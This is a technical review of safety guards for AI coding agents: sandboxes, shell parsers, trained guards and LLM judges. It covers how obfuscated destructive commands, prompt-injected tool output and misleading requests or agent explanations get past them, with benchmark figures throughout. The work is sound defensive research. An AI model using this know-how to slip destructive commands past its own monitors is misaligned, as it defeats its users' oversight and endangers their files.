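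Neither figure covers destructive commands inside the project folder, where most of the user's work is. The sandbox lets an agent edit that folder so that it can do its job. In the suite of 28 cases that change the folder's contents, the sandbox blocked all 8 attempts to alter Git's records and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary files. The classifier labeled 27 of the 28 safe, including the deletion of a whole folder. Since Git's records survive, the user can recover any version saved there, but not uncommitted changes or files that Git ignores. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within the sandbox's limits. For instance, an agent could alter an installed package that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. For such cases, OpenAI relies on the model's training and alignment.

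A score for the whole system reflects the model as well as the guards. Li also ran live trials in which two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, operated the eight products. With restrictions switched on, forbidden effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 24 of 33 with DeepSeek, although the guards were identical. In six of DeepSeek's nine remaining trials, the model never issued a shell command. In two more, it wrapped the command in another one, and the new form happened to require approval. A guard stopped the original command in only one trial. The products were safer with DeepSeek, but someone who scored only the complete system might wrongly credit the guards for the difference.

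Li's prompts asked the models directly to run the commands, so the trials show that the effects are possible, but not how often they would occur in ordinary work. At least one targeted effect occurred with each of the 16 combinations of product and model. In two of those combinations, both with Continue, this depended on a default that lets shell commands run when no person is present.

One way to separate these influences is to keep the model fixed and change one setting at a time. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents this way in 2,500 trials, all with the model GLM-5.2. Each task combined a legitimate job with an attack, and separate checks recorded whether each succeeded. Turning on automatic approval raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. Read-only mode lowered it from 8.3% to 0.8%, but task performance fell by 34 percentage points.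 Network isolation lowered it from 57.1% to 0.8%, and task performance fell by 24.5 points.

Such a comparison helps a user decide which setting to turn on. It doesn't show that a guard recognised anything, because read-only mode stops disguised and plain deletions for the same reason. Testing whether guards detect disguised commands requires scoring their verdicts, while testing whether a user would lose files requires scoring the commands' effects, with the sandbox in place and the project folder included. ParseGap records both for Codex, which makes the gap between them visible.

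A developer who trusts the sandbox more than the guard can run every command inside it. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that do this for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi, using a separate Linux environment that can access only the folders and network hosts the user has allowed. How the guard parses a command then matters much less, except in the folders the agent is allowed to change.

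### Running the checked plan instead of the string

Li's proposed repair, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It handles a command in four steps:

1. It translates the string into a plan, a tree that records each command, its words, its redirections and how the commands connect. It supports only part of Bash's language and escalates anything else.
2. It checks the plan against the user's policy and against a specification for each program, which lists the options and the number of arguments that the program may receive.
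3. It performs the expansions itself, such as filling in variables and wildcards, and checks the finished words again.
4. It asks the operating system to start each program with exactly those words. No shell ever receives the string.

For `ls $folder`, ShellPlan would fill in the variable, check the result and start `ls` with that result as its argument. If ShellPlan interpreted the string differently from Bash, the command could still behave unexpectedly, but the difference could no longer cause an unchecked command to run.

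The specifications in the second step are allowlists for arguments, so an option missing from a specification causes a false alarm, whereas one missing from a denylist could let a harmful command through. Li wrote specifications for 20 common programs. They are essential to the design because reading the string only once does not restrict arguments, and an earlier version without them still allowed 32 of the 55 inspection-program cases.

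ShellPlan also leaves the sandbox alone, so an approval can never switch it off.

Li supports the design with two proofs. The first shows that ShellPlan directly starts only programs from the approved plan and a few fixed checks of its own. The second limits which files and programs an approved plan can affect, assuming that programs outside the project folder are trustworthy and that each specified program behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of the second assumption by checking whether 1,213 options take the next word as their value, and found no mismatches with the specifications. The second proof does not cover programs that run a project's own code, such as test runners. Coding agents use these programs constantly, and checking their arguments cannot predict what the project's code will do.

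Jing's guard is similar, but it judges a structured action (an operation, its targets and the identity of the program) instead of shell text. If an agent submits such actions directly, there is no shell string to misread. Existing agents write shell commands, however, so Jing also needs a translator, which does not interpret some constructions, such as pipelines that pass one program's output to another. ShellPlan handles many of those and fits existing agents better, but it has to reimplement part of Bash.

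### Protection and cost with ten models

Li compared ShellPlan with Roo Code's gate, an LLM judge and no guard. Ten models each attempted 19 tasks under each of the four arrangements, for 760 runs. Nine tasks contained attacks, six were standard development work, and four involved shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Nobody was available to approve commands, so escalated commands did not run.

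| | No guard | Roo Code's gate | LLM judge | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (of 90) | 62 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | 93 | 84 | 87 | 74 |
| – standard development (of 60) | 53 | 45 | 50 | 49 |
| – unsupported shell features (of 40) | 40 | 39 | 37 | 25 |
| Median guard time per task | 0 ms | 2.11 ms | 6,062 ms | 1.28 ms |

Roo Code's gate made little difference to the attacks and caused nine harmless tasks to fail. The LLM judge stopped most of the attacks but added about six seconds to a typical task. ShellPlan stopped them all in just over a millisecond. Li's confidence intervals for the share of attacks that get through are 0% to 4.1% for ShellPlan and 3.1% to 13.8% for the judge. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the 90 runs repeat the same nine attacks with different models. The experiment also tested only one judge, DeepSeek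 V4.1 Flash, so it provides little evidence about judges in general or about how they handle the same action written differently.

Agents completed 74 tasks with ShellPlan, 19 fewer than with no guard, and 15 of those 19 were tasks that Li had designed to trigger escalation. On standard development work, they completed 49 of 60 tasks with ShellPlan and 53 without a guard. The six larger models completed all 36 of their standard tasks either way, while the four smaller ones fell from 17 of 24 to 13. When ShellPlan escalated something during a harmless task, the agent often found an acceptable way to continue, and agents finished 36 of the 54 such tasks. Capable models seem to adapt to a strict guard fairly easily, but a developer who runs a small model on a laptop would notice its effect much more.

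No person reviewed the commands that ShellPlan escalated. A user could have approved the harmless ones, allowing the agent to complete some of the tasks it failed, but could also have approved an attack. Most of Anthropic's paid testers accepted a plainly dangerous command, so the zero in the table applies only to agents that treat an escalation as a refusal.

### One author's tests and other people's commands

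Li designed ShellPlan, wrote the reference policy, built the test suites and chose the comparison in which ShellPlan performed best. ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 active cases, but a guard that blocks everything would score the same. The zero is also not a result on unseen cases, because Li had already run the earlier version on the 55 inspection-program cases and learned from the failures that the guard needed specifications. ShellPlan also stopped 8 active cases that Li describes as held out, but a guard that misses up to 31% of such cases could plausibly stop all 8.

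Li's own reviews of the code are more informative in some ways. The first found eight security flaws, and the second, on a later version, found six more. None of the 21 active attacks in the third review, on the final version, succeeded, but that review exposed an unusual arrangement of Git's files that ShellPlan failed to protect. The trend is encouraging, but all three reviews covered only problems that the guard's designer could think of.

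Jing's guard also got every case right in a fixed set of 61, so Jing deliberately broke the guard's code in 50 different ways to see whether the tests would detect the changes. They missed four, three of them because the tests had gaps. Repeating this exercise with ParseGap's suites would show how many possible flaws in ShellPlan could go undetected despite its scores of zero.

The external evaluation is stronger evidence because Li fixed the predictions and scoring method before running it and used commands from other sources. These included 60 recorded sessions of agents repairing real software and 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection that pairs English requests with shell commands. In the recorded sessions, ShellPlan allowed 348 commands under the read-only policy. Five of them made Git refresh an internal index file, an exception Li had written into the assumptions, and none had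 any other forbidden effect.

ShellPlan rejected a larger share of harmless commands than in the ten-model test. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only commands, about 75%. In 12 sessions with the agent OpenHands, it admitted none of the 108, because the agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan does not track. It admitted 28.5% of the NL2Bash commands, although many of those do more than read. One NL2Bash command produced different output than it did in Bash, contrary to Li's prediction that none would.

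A guard that checks the model's commands cannot stop a program that the agent software starts by itself. Li found that Codex, while starting up, ran a program specified in the project's own settings, outside the sandbox and before the model had proposed anything. Li's study covers only Linux and one version of Bash, and it excludes closed products whose terms forbid automated testing. Other researchers cannot yet rerun the tests, because Li plans to release the software only after the 90-day disclosure period.

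The recorded sessions also show that a checker that misses nearly half of the disguised cases can look almost as good on everyday commands as one that misses none. Agents doing routine repairs rarely write a harmful command in a form that would test a parser. Under the read-only policy, 9 of the 353 everyday commands that Roo Code's checker allowed (2.5%) had a forbidden effect, against 5 of 348 (1.4%) for ShellPlan. On the adversarial templates, under the same policy, Roo Code's checker let through 45.9% of the forbidden commands and ShellPlan let through none. Because the first percentages are shares of allowed commands and the second are shares of forbidden ones, they can be compared between checkers but not between tests. The everyday commands did expose weaknesses in Cline, where more than half of the allowed commands broke the policy, and in OpenCode, where about 14% did.

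## Trained guards and LLM judges when the same action is written differently

In principle, trained guards and LLM judges could recognise a deletion however the agent writes it, even in ways no rule writer foresaw, because they don't need a list of programs or a grammar of the shell. But developers mostly train and test these guards on tidy tool calls, while coding agents write shell commands and scripts.

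### How TS-Guard learns to judge an action

Mou and colleagues built TS-Guard's benchmark, TS-Bench, from single steps of agents' work. Each step's proposed action consists of a short explanation of the agent's intent, a tool name, and the tool's arguments in JSON.

The three labels, safe (0), controversial (0.5) and unsafe (1), depend on the purpose as well as the action. Generating an image is safe when the user wants a nature video but controversial when the user wants a fake video of two politicians talking. Posting that fake video as real is unsafe.

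In the AgentHarm part of the benchmark, human experts identified the harmful tools. If a request is malicious, a call to one of these tools is labeled unsafe, and any other call is labeled controversial. In the Agent Security Bench part, the label depends on whether the tool belongs to an attack and how aggressive it is. About half of those attack tools have names or descriptions that reveal their purpose, and one is called DestructiveMaintenance. A guard can learn to spot such names, but this helps little with a coding agent, which uses the same shell tool to list files and to delete them.

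Mou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it on 2,193 labelled steps. For each step, the model writes 16 answers. Every answer contains a brief analysis and judges whether the request is malicious, whether an outside attack caused the action, and how harmful the action is. The reward for an answer is

- reward = 1 − (number of wrong judgments ÷ 3)

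Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding all three judgments led to fewer false alarms than rewarding only the last.

Most of the other guards that Mou and colleagues tested were better at catching malicious requests than prompt injection. GPT-4o caught 96% of the dangerous steps in AgentHarm but 60% in Agent Security Bench, where the danger comes from injected instructions. Llama Guard 3, a chat moderation guard, caught 81% and 15%. TS-Guard caught 97% and 94%, although its training data included other parts of Agent Security Bench.

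TS-Guard's results also depend on whether its middle rating, 0.5, is enough to block an action. If it is, Mou and colleagues' published scores imply that TS-Guard missed 10.5% of unsafe actions on the AgentDojo steps and raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. If only a rating of 1 blocks, it missed 47% and raised almost no false alarms. None of the AgentDojo steps is labeled "controversial", so the whole difference comes from TS-Guard's own uncertainty. It gave the middle rating to more than a third of the unsafe actions.

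### One action in several notations

Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work at the security company Kontext, built ToolRosetta, a test that rewrites the actions in TS-Bench without changing what they do. The table shows an imaginary hotel booking written in each form.

| Form | The proposed action |
|---|---|
| Original | `reserve_hotel` with the arguments `{"hotel": "Riverside"}` |
| Python | `execute_python` with the code `reserve_hotel(hotel="Riverside")` |
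| Shell | `execute_bash` with the command `reserve-hotel --hotel Riverside` |
| Prose | "I will now reserve a room at the hotel Riverside." |
| No explanation | The original call without the agent's statement of intent |

The request, the history and the label stay the same. A short program, not a language model, writes the Python and shell forms. It then parses each form and compares the recovered tool and arguments with the original. The program could convert the arguments of 6,764 of the 7,182 steps, and all of these passed the check.

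Comparing a guard's verdicts on two forms of the same action isolates the effect of how the action is written. If a guard scores 90% on one benchmark of tool calls and 70% on another of shell commands, the second may contain harder cases. When its verdict differs between two forms of one action, the difficulty of the case cannot be the reason, but noise can, because trivial edits can also change a verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this noise with two placebos, one that adds a space to the end of the action and one that adds the definition of an unused Python tool to the list of tools. The extra space alone changed 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts on AgentDojo and 4.1% of those of Llama 4 Maverick, an open general-purpose model. They subtracted the placebo's rate from the rate at which rewriting the action changed verdicts, and they fixed the protocol before running any guard on the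 rewritten actions.

The main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm. Demirkiran and Ernstberger count eleven guards, but two of them are Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without access to the user's request. Five of the others are trained guards, including TS-Guard and the newer StepGuard, which an overlapping group of researchers trained in a different way (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *StepGuard*, 2026). The main test cost a little over $230 in model use and computing time, so a company that sells a guard could easily repeat it.

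### More false alarms, few new misses

The table shows what happened on AgentDojo when the same actions appeared as shell commands. The changes are in percentage points.

| Guard | False alarms, original | Change in shell form | Missed, original | Change in shell form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | 12% | −6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 1% | 0.0 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0% | 0.0 |
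| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | 9% | −6.2 |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | 69% | −34.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 2% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | 1% | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 | 10% | −1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 34% | +1.2 | 3% | −0.6 |

Four of the five trained guards blocked far more harmless actions when the same actions were written differently. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, and it blocked 196 of the 868 harmless actions after allowing them in their original wording. Its false-alarm rate rose by 37.8 points on Agent Security Bench, even though it had trained on part of that benchmark. The general-purpose models' results hardly changed. Across AgentDojo and AgentHarm, the error rates of the two frontier models, Gemini and Claude, moved by at most 3.4 points.

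AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron were at a disadvantage because they were built to judge whole sessions or plans, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps. AgentDoG blocked 63% of harmless actions even before they were rewritten. The fairest comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, which both judge single steps. Of the two, only TS-Guard's results changed much when the actions were rewritten.

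No guard lost its ability to detect dangerous actions when they were written as shell commands. Of the 352 unsafe actions, TS-Guard missed 3 that it had caught before and caught many more that it had previously missed. Llama 4 Maverick had the most new misses, nine, but it also caught more unsafe actions overall. For a developer, the main drawback would be interruptions, and how much they matter depends on what happens after an alarm. When Mou and colleagues used TS-Guard in a framework that ends the session at each alarm, a GPT-4o agent completed 21% of its legitimate AgentDojo tasks. It completed 43% when it instead received TS-Guard's analysis and could try again. About 1% of attacks succeeded in both setups. Those agents made ordinary JSON calls, and an agent that wrote shell commands would probably trigger many more alarms.

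Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard lost some of its ability to tell harmless actions from dangerous ones, because its balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829. They are probably right, but the drop doesn't prove it. A guard that only becomes more cautious also loses balanced accuracy once it has caught most of the dangerous actions, because each further catch brings more false alarms. TS-Guard gives three ratings, so comparing its results on the original and shell forms at both possible cut-offs would help to settle the question.

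It is also unclear whether the alarms came from the shell notation or from the tool's name, which changes to `execute_bash`. The placebo doesn't separate the two, because it only declares a Python tool that the action never uses. A guard that has learned to treat some tool names as warnings might react to the word "bash" whatever follows it. This explanation fits two other results. Python code raised TS-Guard's false alarms on AgentDojo by only 5.3 points, and prose didn't raise them at all, although an English sentence looks less like JSON than a command line does.

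The rewritten commands book hotels, transfer money and send messages. They are all written in a single regular style, with no attempt to hide what they do, and none is a real Unix deletion. The study therefore shows that a trained guard's good score on JSON calls is a poor predictor of how often it will interrupt a coding agent, but it does not measure whether the guard would recognise a disguised destructive command.

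### Removing the agent's explanation

Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's own messages from its judge. ToolRosetta measures the effect of a milder version on other guards by deleting only the explanation attached to the proposed action.

Removing the agent's explanation affected the guards differently. On AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5 raised 3.2 points fewer false alarms and caught as many unsafe actions as before. Demirkiran and Ernstberger attribute this to the agent's text often repeating the injected instruction, which makes a harmless step look suspicious. TS-Guard caught 4.8 points more of the unsafe actions with almost no change in false alarms, so the explanation seems to have made some unsafe actions look acceptable to it. Without the explanation, false alarms rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG, 5.0 points for Nemotron and 3.6 points for Llama. Any change in StepGuard's verdicts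 was within the noise.

Gemini was tested without the user's request to find out where a guard learns what the agent is trying to do. On AgentHarm, where the request itself is malicious, this version's recall on unsafe actions fell by 4.4 points when the agent's explanation was removed too, while the version with the request lost nothing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger take this as evidence that guards infer intent from the agent's explanation. The results better support the narrower conclusion that Gemini needs either the request or the explanation, but not both. The evidence is also thin, because the AgentHarm recall figures appear to cover only the 200 or so actions labeled "unsafe" and to exclude the controversial ones, which makes 4.4 points a net change of about nine actions in one model.

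### Why StepGuard may have held steady

TS-Guard was trained only on JSON calls, but this does not explain its false alarms, because StepGuard was also trained on JSON calls. Model size does not explain the difference either. StepGuard has four billion parameters, fewer than TS-Guard, and AgentDoG, which is the same size as StepGuard, changed by almost 30 points.

StepGuard's training data is a better candidate. Zheng and colleagues generate it in four steps:

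1. A model plans a realistic task in which exactly one action is the first unsafe one, and a simulator plays the task through.
2. The program keeps everything before that action and generates a new continuation in which the agent refuses.
3. It generates another continuation from the same point, in which the agent notices the risk and finishes the task safely.
4. It generates a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.

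The guard trains on safe and unsafe actions that follow an identical history, and on harmless tasks that use the same tools. Zheng and colleagues included the harmless tasks to stop the guard from treating a tool's identity as a sign of danger. If TS-Guard was reacting to the name `execute_bash`, this kind of training would be a natural remedy.

StepGuard also went through a training stage that corrects for a bias towards blocking or allowing. Each training example produces a learning signal *A*, and Zheng and colleagues replace it with

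- *A′* = *c* × *ω* × *A*

Here *c* is larger for the label, safe or unsafe, that is rarer in the current batch, and *ω* rises above 1 for the label on which the guard is currently less accurate. In their tests, this reduced the gap between accuracy on safe and unsafe actions from 13 points to 8. A guard less biased towards blocking might also raise fewer false alarms when an action is written in an unfamiliar notation.

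The two guards differ in too many ways to choose between these explanations. They started from different base models, and StepGuard was first trained on about 3,000 written examples, a stage that TS-Guard's training did not include. In ToolRosetta, StepGuard also received the tool and its arguments as separate fields, while TS-Guard received running text. Separate fields alone do not make a guard stable, because the three least stable guards received them too. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the cause. Retraining StepGuard without the harmless tasks that reuse the same tools would be a more direct test.

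In Zheng and colleagues' own comparison, StepGuard was more accurate than TS-Guard on AgentDojo (95.7% against 91.7%) but less accurate on AgentHarm (73.8% against 76.2%).

Another possible factor is general skill with structured data, such as tables, JSON and code. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) compared guards on sessions with several tool calls. According to a blog summary, copilot-autogent's *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, a guard's performance correlated strongly with its performance on structured-data tasks (0.79) and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. This would help explain why large general-purpose models, which are trained on a lot of code, are so stable in ToolRosetta. It also suggests that scores on chat jailbreaks are a poor guide to how well a guard will work for agents.

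The correlation can't explain StepGuard, because none of these studies compared its skill with structured data to TS-Guard's. Chen and colleagues also compared different models on the same sessions, without changing how the actions were written. Running TS-Guard's base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through ToolRosetta would help identify the source of the problem. If the base model were stable, the training that turned it into a guard would be at fault. Otherwise, a stronger base model might solve the problem.

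### Obfuscated commands in CARE's tests

The test for CARE, Liu and colleagues' parser-based guard, is closer to the problem because it uses real shell commands and disguises some of them. It compares CARE with general-purpose judges and trained content-moderation guards, but does not include TS-Guard or StepGuard.

To undo common rewritings, CARE removes outer layers that only start another shell, simplifies quotation marks, decodes some encoded text and fills in simple variables. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

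- risk = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × known patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE lets a command run if its score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the score is 0.35 or higher. For scores in between, some strong warning signs are enough to block the command, and an LLM judge decides the remaining cases.

The main test has 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. The dangerous ones include 137 from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate known attack techniques. CARE missed 24% of the dangerous commands and stopped 0.9% of the harmless ones. An LLM judge using Qwen3-Coder-30B, which saw only the command, missed 33% and stopped 11%. Liu and colleagues put only 26 of the 220 dangerous commands in the destructive family, in a breakdown they describe as approximate. CARE caught 23 of those and the judge caught 22, but 26 commands are far too few to rank the two.

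CARE can also have the same weakness as a denylist. A program that is missing from its vocabulary gets 0.35 for meaning, which adds only 0.105 to the total. If nothing else about the command looks suspicious, it runs. Without the LLM judge, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 cut the misses from 24% to 3%, but false alarms rose from 2% to 23%.

A separate set does contain disguised commands. Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 dangerous commands with each of five obfuscation techniques and paired the resulting 250 with 250 undisguised harmless commands. The table compares the results with those of the main test. For Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian, another content-moderation model, the share of disguised commands missed is calculated from the scores Liu and colleagues published.

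| Guard | Missed, main test | Missed, disguised | False alarms, main test | False alarms, disguised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 patterns | 82.7% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| LLM judge | 32.7% | 1.6% | 11.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.5% | about 12% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 17.7% | about 0.4% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| CARE without its judge | 24.1% | 8.4% | 1.8% | 13.2% |
| CARE | 24.1% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 11.6% |

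Every guard, even the pattern list, missed a smaller share of the disguised commands than of the commands in the main test. Since disguise surely doesn't make a pattern list work better, the 50 original commands were probably more blatant than the average dangerous command in the main test. Liu and colleagues do not report how the guards did on those 50 before the rewriting, so the results don't show how much the disguise itself reduced each guard's detection rate. ToolRosetta's paired design would have shown this.

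Another problem is that the harmless commands are undisguised, so a guard could score very well here by blocking anything that looks strange. Deliberate obfuscation is often a sign of bad intent, but obfuscated versions of `echo` and `ls` would show whether the guard had worked out what the command does or had only noticed the obfuscation. Part of CARE's structural score is based on obfuscation alone, since nested constructions raise the risk whatever they contain.

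With those reservations, the LLM judge did well, catching all the commands that Liu and colleagues had hidden by encoding, by nesting or inside an outer layer, and 94% of those with unusual spacing. CARE was weakest on encoded text, where it missed 8 of 50. Llama Guard 3 had a higher combined score on obfuscated commands than CARE, though it took longer. Liu and colleagues' statement that CARE scored highest holds only among the guards that answer within 50 milliseconds.

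False alarms were much more common in this test than in the main one. The pool of harmless commands includes 170 that contain alarming words but are safe in context, such as those that delete temporary files. Liu and colleagues do not score these separately. If these commands made up their expected share of the sample and accounted for all of CARE's false alarms, CARE would have stopped more than a third of them. The true figure could be much lower, but it would matter to a developer who often cleans up files.

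CARE generalised less well to other unfamiliar attacks. Its published scores imply that it missed about 41% of the commands from GTFOBins, the catalogue of misusable programs, when those commands used programs its GTFOBins rules did not cover. It missed about 46% of the commands from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks. The list of 22 patterns missed only about 30% of the Exploit-DB commands, because many of those attacks use stock phrases. The LLM judge missed about 12% of the GTFOBins commands and 28% of the Exploit-DB commands, but it stopped more than a fifth of harmless commands in each test.

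Liu and colleagues also ran 600 commands in Docker containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Qwen3-Coder-30B had written the commands in response to prompts asking for attacks. Without a guard, 74.8% of them ran successfully. CARE without its judge cut this to 37.3%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.5%. The judge approved commands that the fixed rules had already stopped, even though its prompt told it to block whenever it was uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the judge was the same model that had written the commands. Successful execution is a loose measure of harm, since a command can run without doing serious damage. Still, the result suggests that adding a language model judge does not always make a guard safer. In the main test, however, the same judge corrected three false alarms and let no additional dangerous command through.

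### Restoring a standard form before judging

Demirkiran and Ernstberger propose a fix for the false alarms in ToolRosetta. A parser of about forty lines converts each Python or shell form back into the original JSON call before the guard judges it. The guard's input is then identical to the original call, so its verdict is the same apart from noise. The fix would be useful to anyone whose agent calls a fixed set of tools through a command line.

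It works because every command in ToolRosetta began as a JSON call. An ordinary shell command has no original call to recover, so a translator would have to invent one, such as a "delete file" action with a path as its argument, for every program and option that can delete a file. Chen and Lin's count of deletion commands missing from denylists suggests how much work this would take. Variables, wildcards and pipelines would make it harder still. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their parser is no defence for arbitrary code.

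Translation is most likely to fail on disguised commands. If the translator misreads a command, the guard receives a plausible description of the wrong action, which may be worse than the confusing original. The parsers that Li tested carry the same risk. CARE reduces it by keeping the original text next to the simplified version and by blocking a command that it can't parse if the text contains a high-risk term. A translator could also send everything it can't fully interpret to a person, but coding agents write complicated commands so often that this would mean constant prompts.

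The alternative is to train the guard on more than one notation. *UniGuard* (2026) does this with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters and tests it on records of agents' work in formats absent from its training data. This test shows whether the guard handles new formats in general, but the actions change along with the format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of notation. Testing the same guard on ToolRosetta's paired actions, and then on real deletion commands in plain and obfuscated versions, would show how much of the problem the training solves.

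## When the request or the agent's explanation misleads the guard

Even a guard that reads every command correctly can allow a destructive one if the surrounding words make it look acceptable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a task in which a user asks an agent to run a database migration, a routine change to a database's structure, with a tool that comes with the project. The tool also deletes three of the database's tables. The agent proposes exactly the command the user asked for, and auto mode, Claude Code's guard, allowed it. (Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, not Anthropic's own model.)

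In this example, the request and the tool's name make the command look routine, though nobody lies to the guard. Other cases involve a false claim about permission or the target, or a claim that the whole session is only a test. The claim can come from the user, the agent, or a web page the agent has read. An honest but vague request can also mislead the guard if the guard takes it to permit more than the user meant.

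### What each input adds

| Input | What the guard can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The proposed action | The text can be obfuscated, or a script can do more than its name suggests |
| User's request | What the user wants and permits | Vague wording can seem to permit too much, and false claims can pass as permission |
| Earlier commands | Effects that the agent assembles over several steps | Permission for one action can look like permission for the next |
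| Agent's explanation | The purpose of the step | The agent can rationalise a bad decision or repeat an attacker's instruction |
| Files and tool output | What a script contains and where the agent found its target | An attacker can plant instructions in them |

Wu and colleagues measured what some of these inputs contribute. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless request leads the agent to run a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They had one model approve or block the agent's commands and varied the inputs it received. In some versions, the model also received a report of the command's effects, which their system, Caper, produces by running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

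| What the guard received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

With no guard, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The dialogue reduced the harm, but it also made the guard block more of the safe twins. A dangerous task and its twin look the same until someone inspects or runs the tool, so more conversation mostly made the guard more likely to block both.

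When the guard had information about what the command had done, adding the dialogue seems to have made it perform worse. Harm occurred in about 8 of the 102 tasks with the dialogue and in 1 without it. The dialogue may have led the guard to treat some of the damage as part of the job, although the difference is only seven tasks and Wu and colleagues ran each task once. Destroying the protected file was also wrong in every task, so the guard never needed to use the request to determine whether the user had ordered the deletion.

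Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that distinction in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, using scenarios in which the proposed operation stays the same while the evidence about permission changes. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active but forbidden after someone revokes the delegation. Each scenario has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a guard that ignores the evidence gets half of them wrong. Two of the eight guards, one using the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B and the other using GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, the chat moderation guard, allowed all 80 lawful operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

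Jing and colleagues also found that a guard's score on forbidden operations can overstate its ability to recognize them. In one test, the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B had to give its verdict with structured reasons. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but 58 were blocked only because the program could not read the model's answer. The same problem blocked many lawful operations, and only 10 of 80 ran. When the researchers forced the answer into a fixed format, 71 lawful operations ran and no forbidden ones did.

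These scenarios contain no shell commands. They also state the policy and the evidence explicitly, whereas permission in a coding session is often a few casual words from an hour earlier.

When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the agent's own explanation, some guards raised fewer false alarms and others raised more.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses only some of these inputs. According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, an action passes through up to four steps:

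1. Claude Code checks a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and the user's own rules. Actions that match an allow rule run immediately, except that auto mode suspends very broad rules.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder without consulting the judge, because the user can review those edits through version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the first stage of the judge, which answers only yes or no. Its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking".
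4. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. It can overturn the first verdict.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only where the first has raised a concern.

The judge's prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block and a short list of exceptions. After applying these, the judge checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions, including sending code or secrets to outsiders, that the judge is supposed to block even when the user asks for them.

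Besides the agent's prose, Anthropic removes the agent's descriptions of its tool calls and the tools' output from the judge's input, leaving the user's messages and the bare tool calls. It removes the output because attackers usually plant instructions there. A separate program scans the output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and tool output to what the judge received. The judge then did worse on the overeager actions, possibly because the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's account more influence. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

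If the judge doesn't see tool output and an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or invented it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on a task with a similar gap. The user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice. The current payment is 1,100 and the notice says the rent will rise by 100, so the correct new payment is 1,200. Auto mode allowed a payment of 1,200 and blocked payments of 0 and 0.01. The judge had neither the notice nor the current payment, so it was presumably relying on what a normal rent looks like. A payment of 12,000 would have been a harder test, but the agent never proposed it.

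The user's messages influence the guard much more. Sharma and colleagues usually tested an action by putting an instruction to perform it in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action they tested. This is partly reasonable, because a user who names an exact action has authorised it. But it also makes the user's message the most effective place for a false claim, for example in text the user pasted from a web page without reading it closely.

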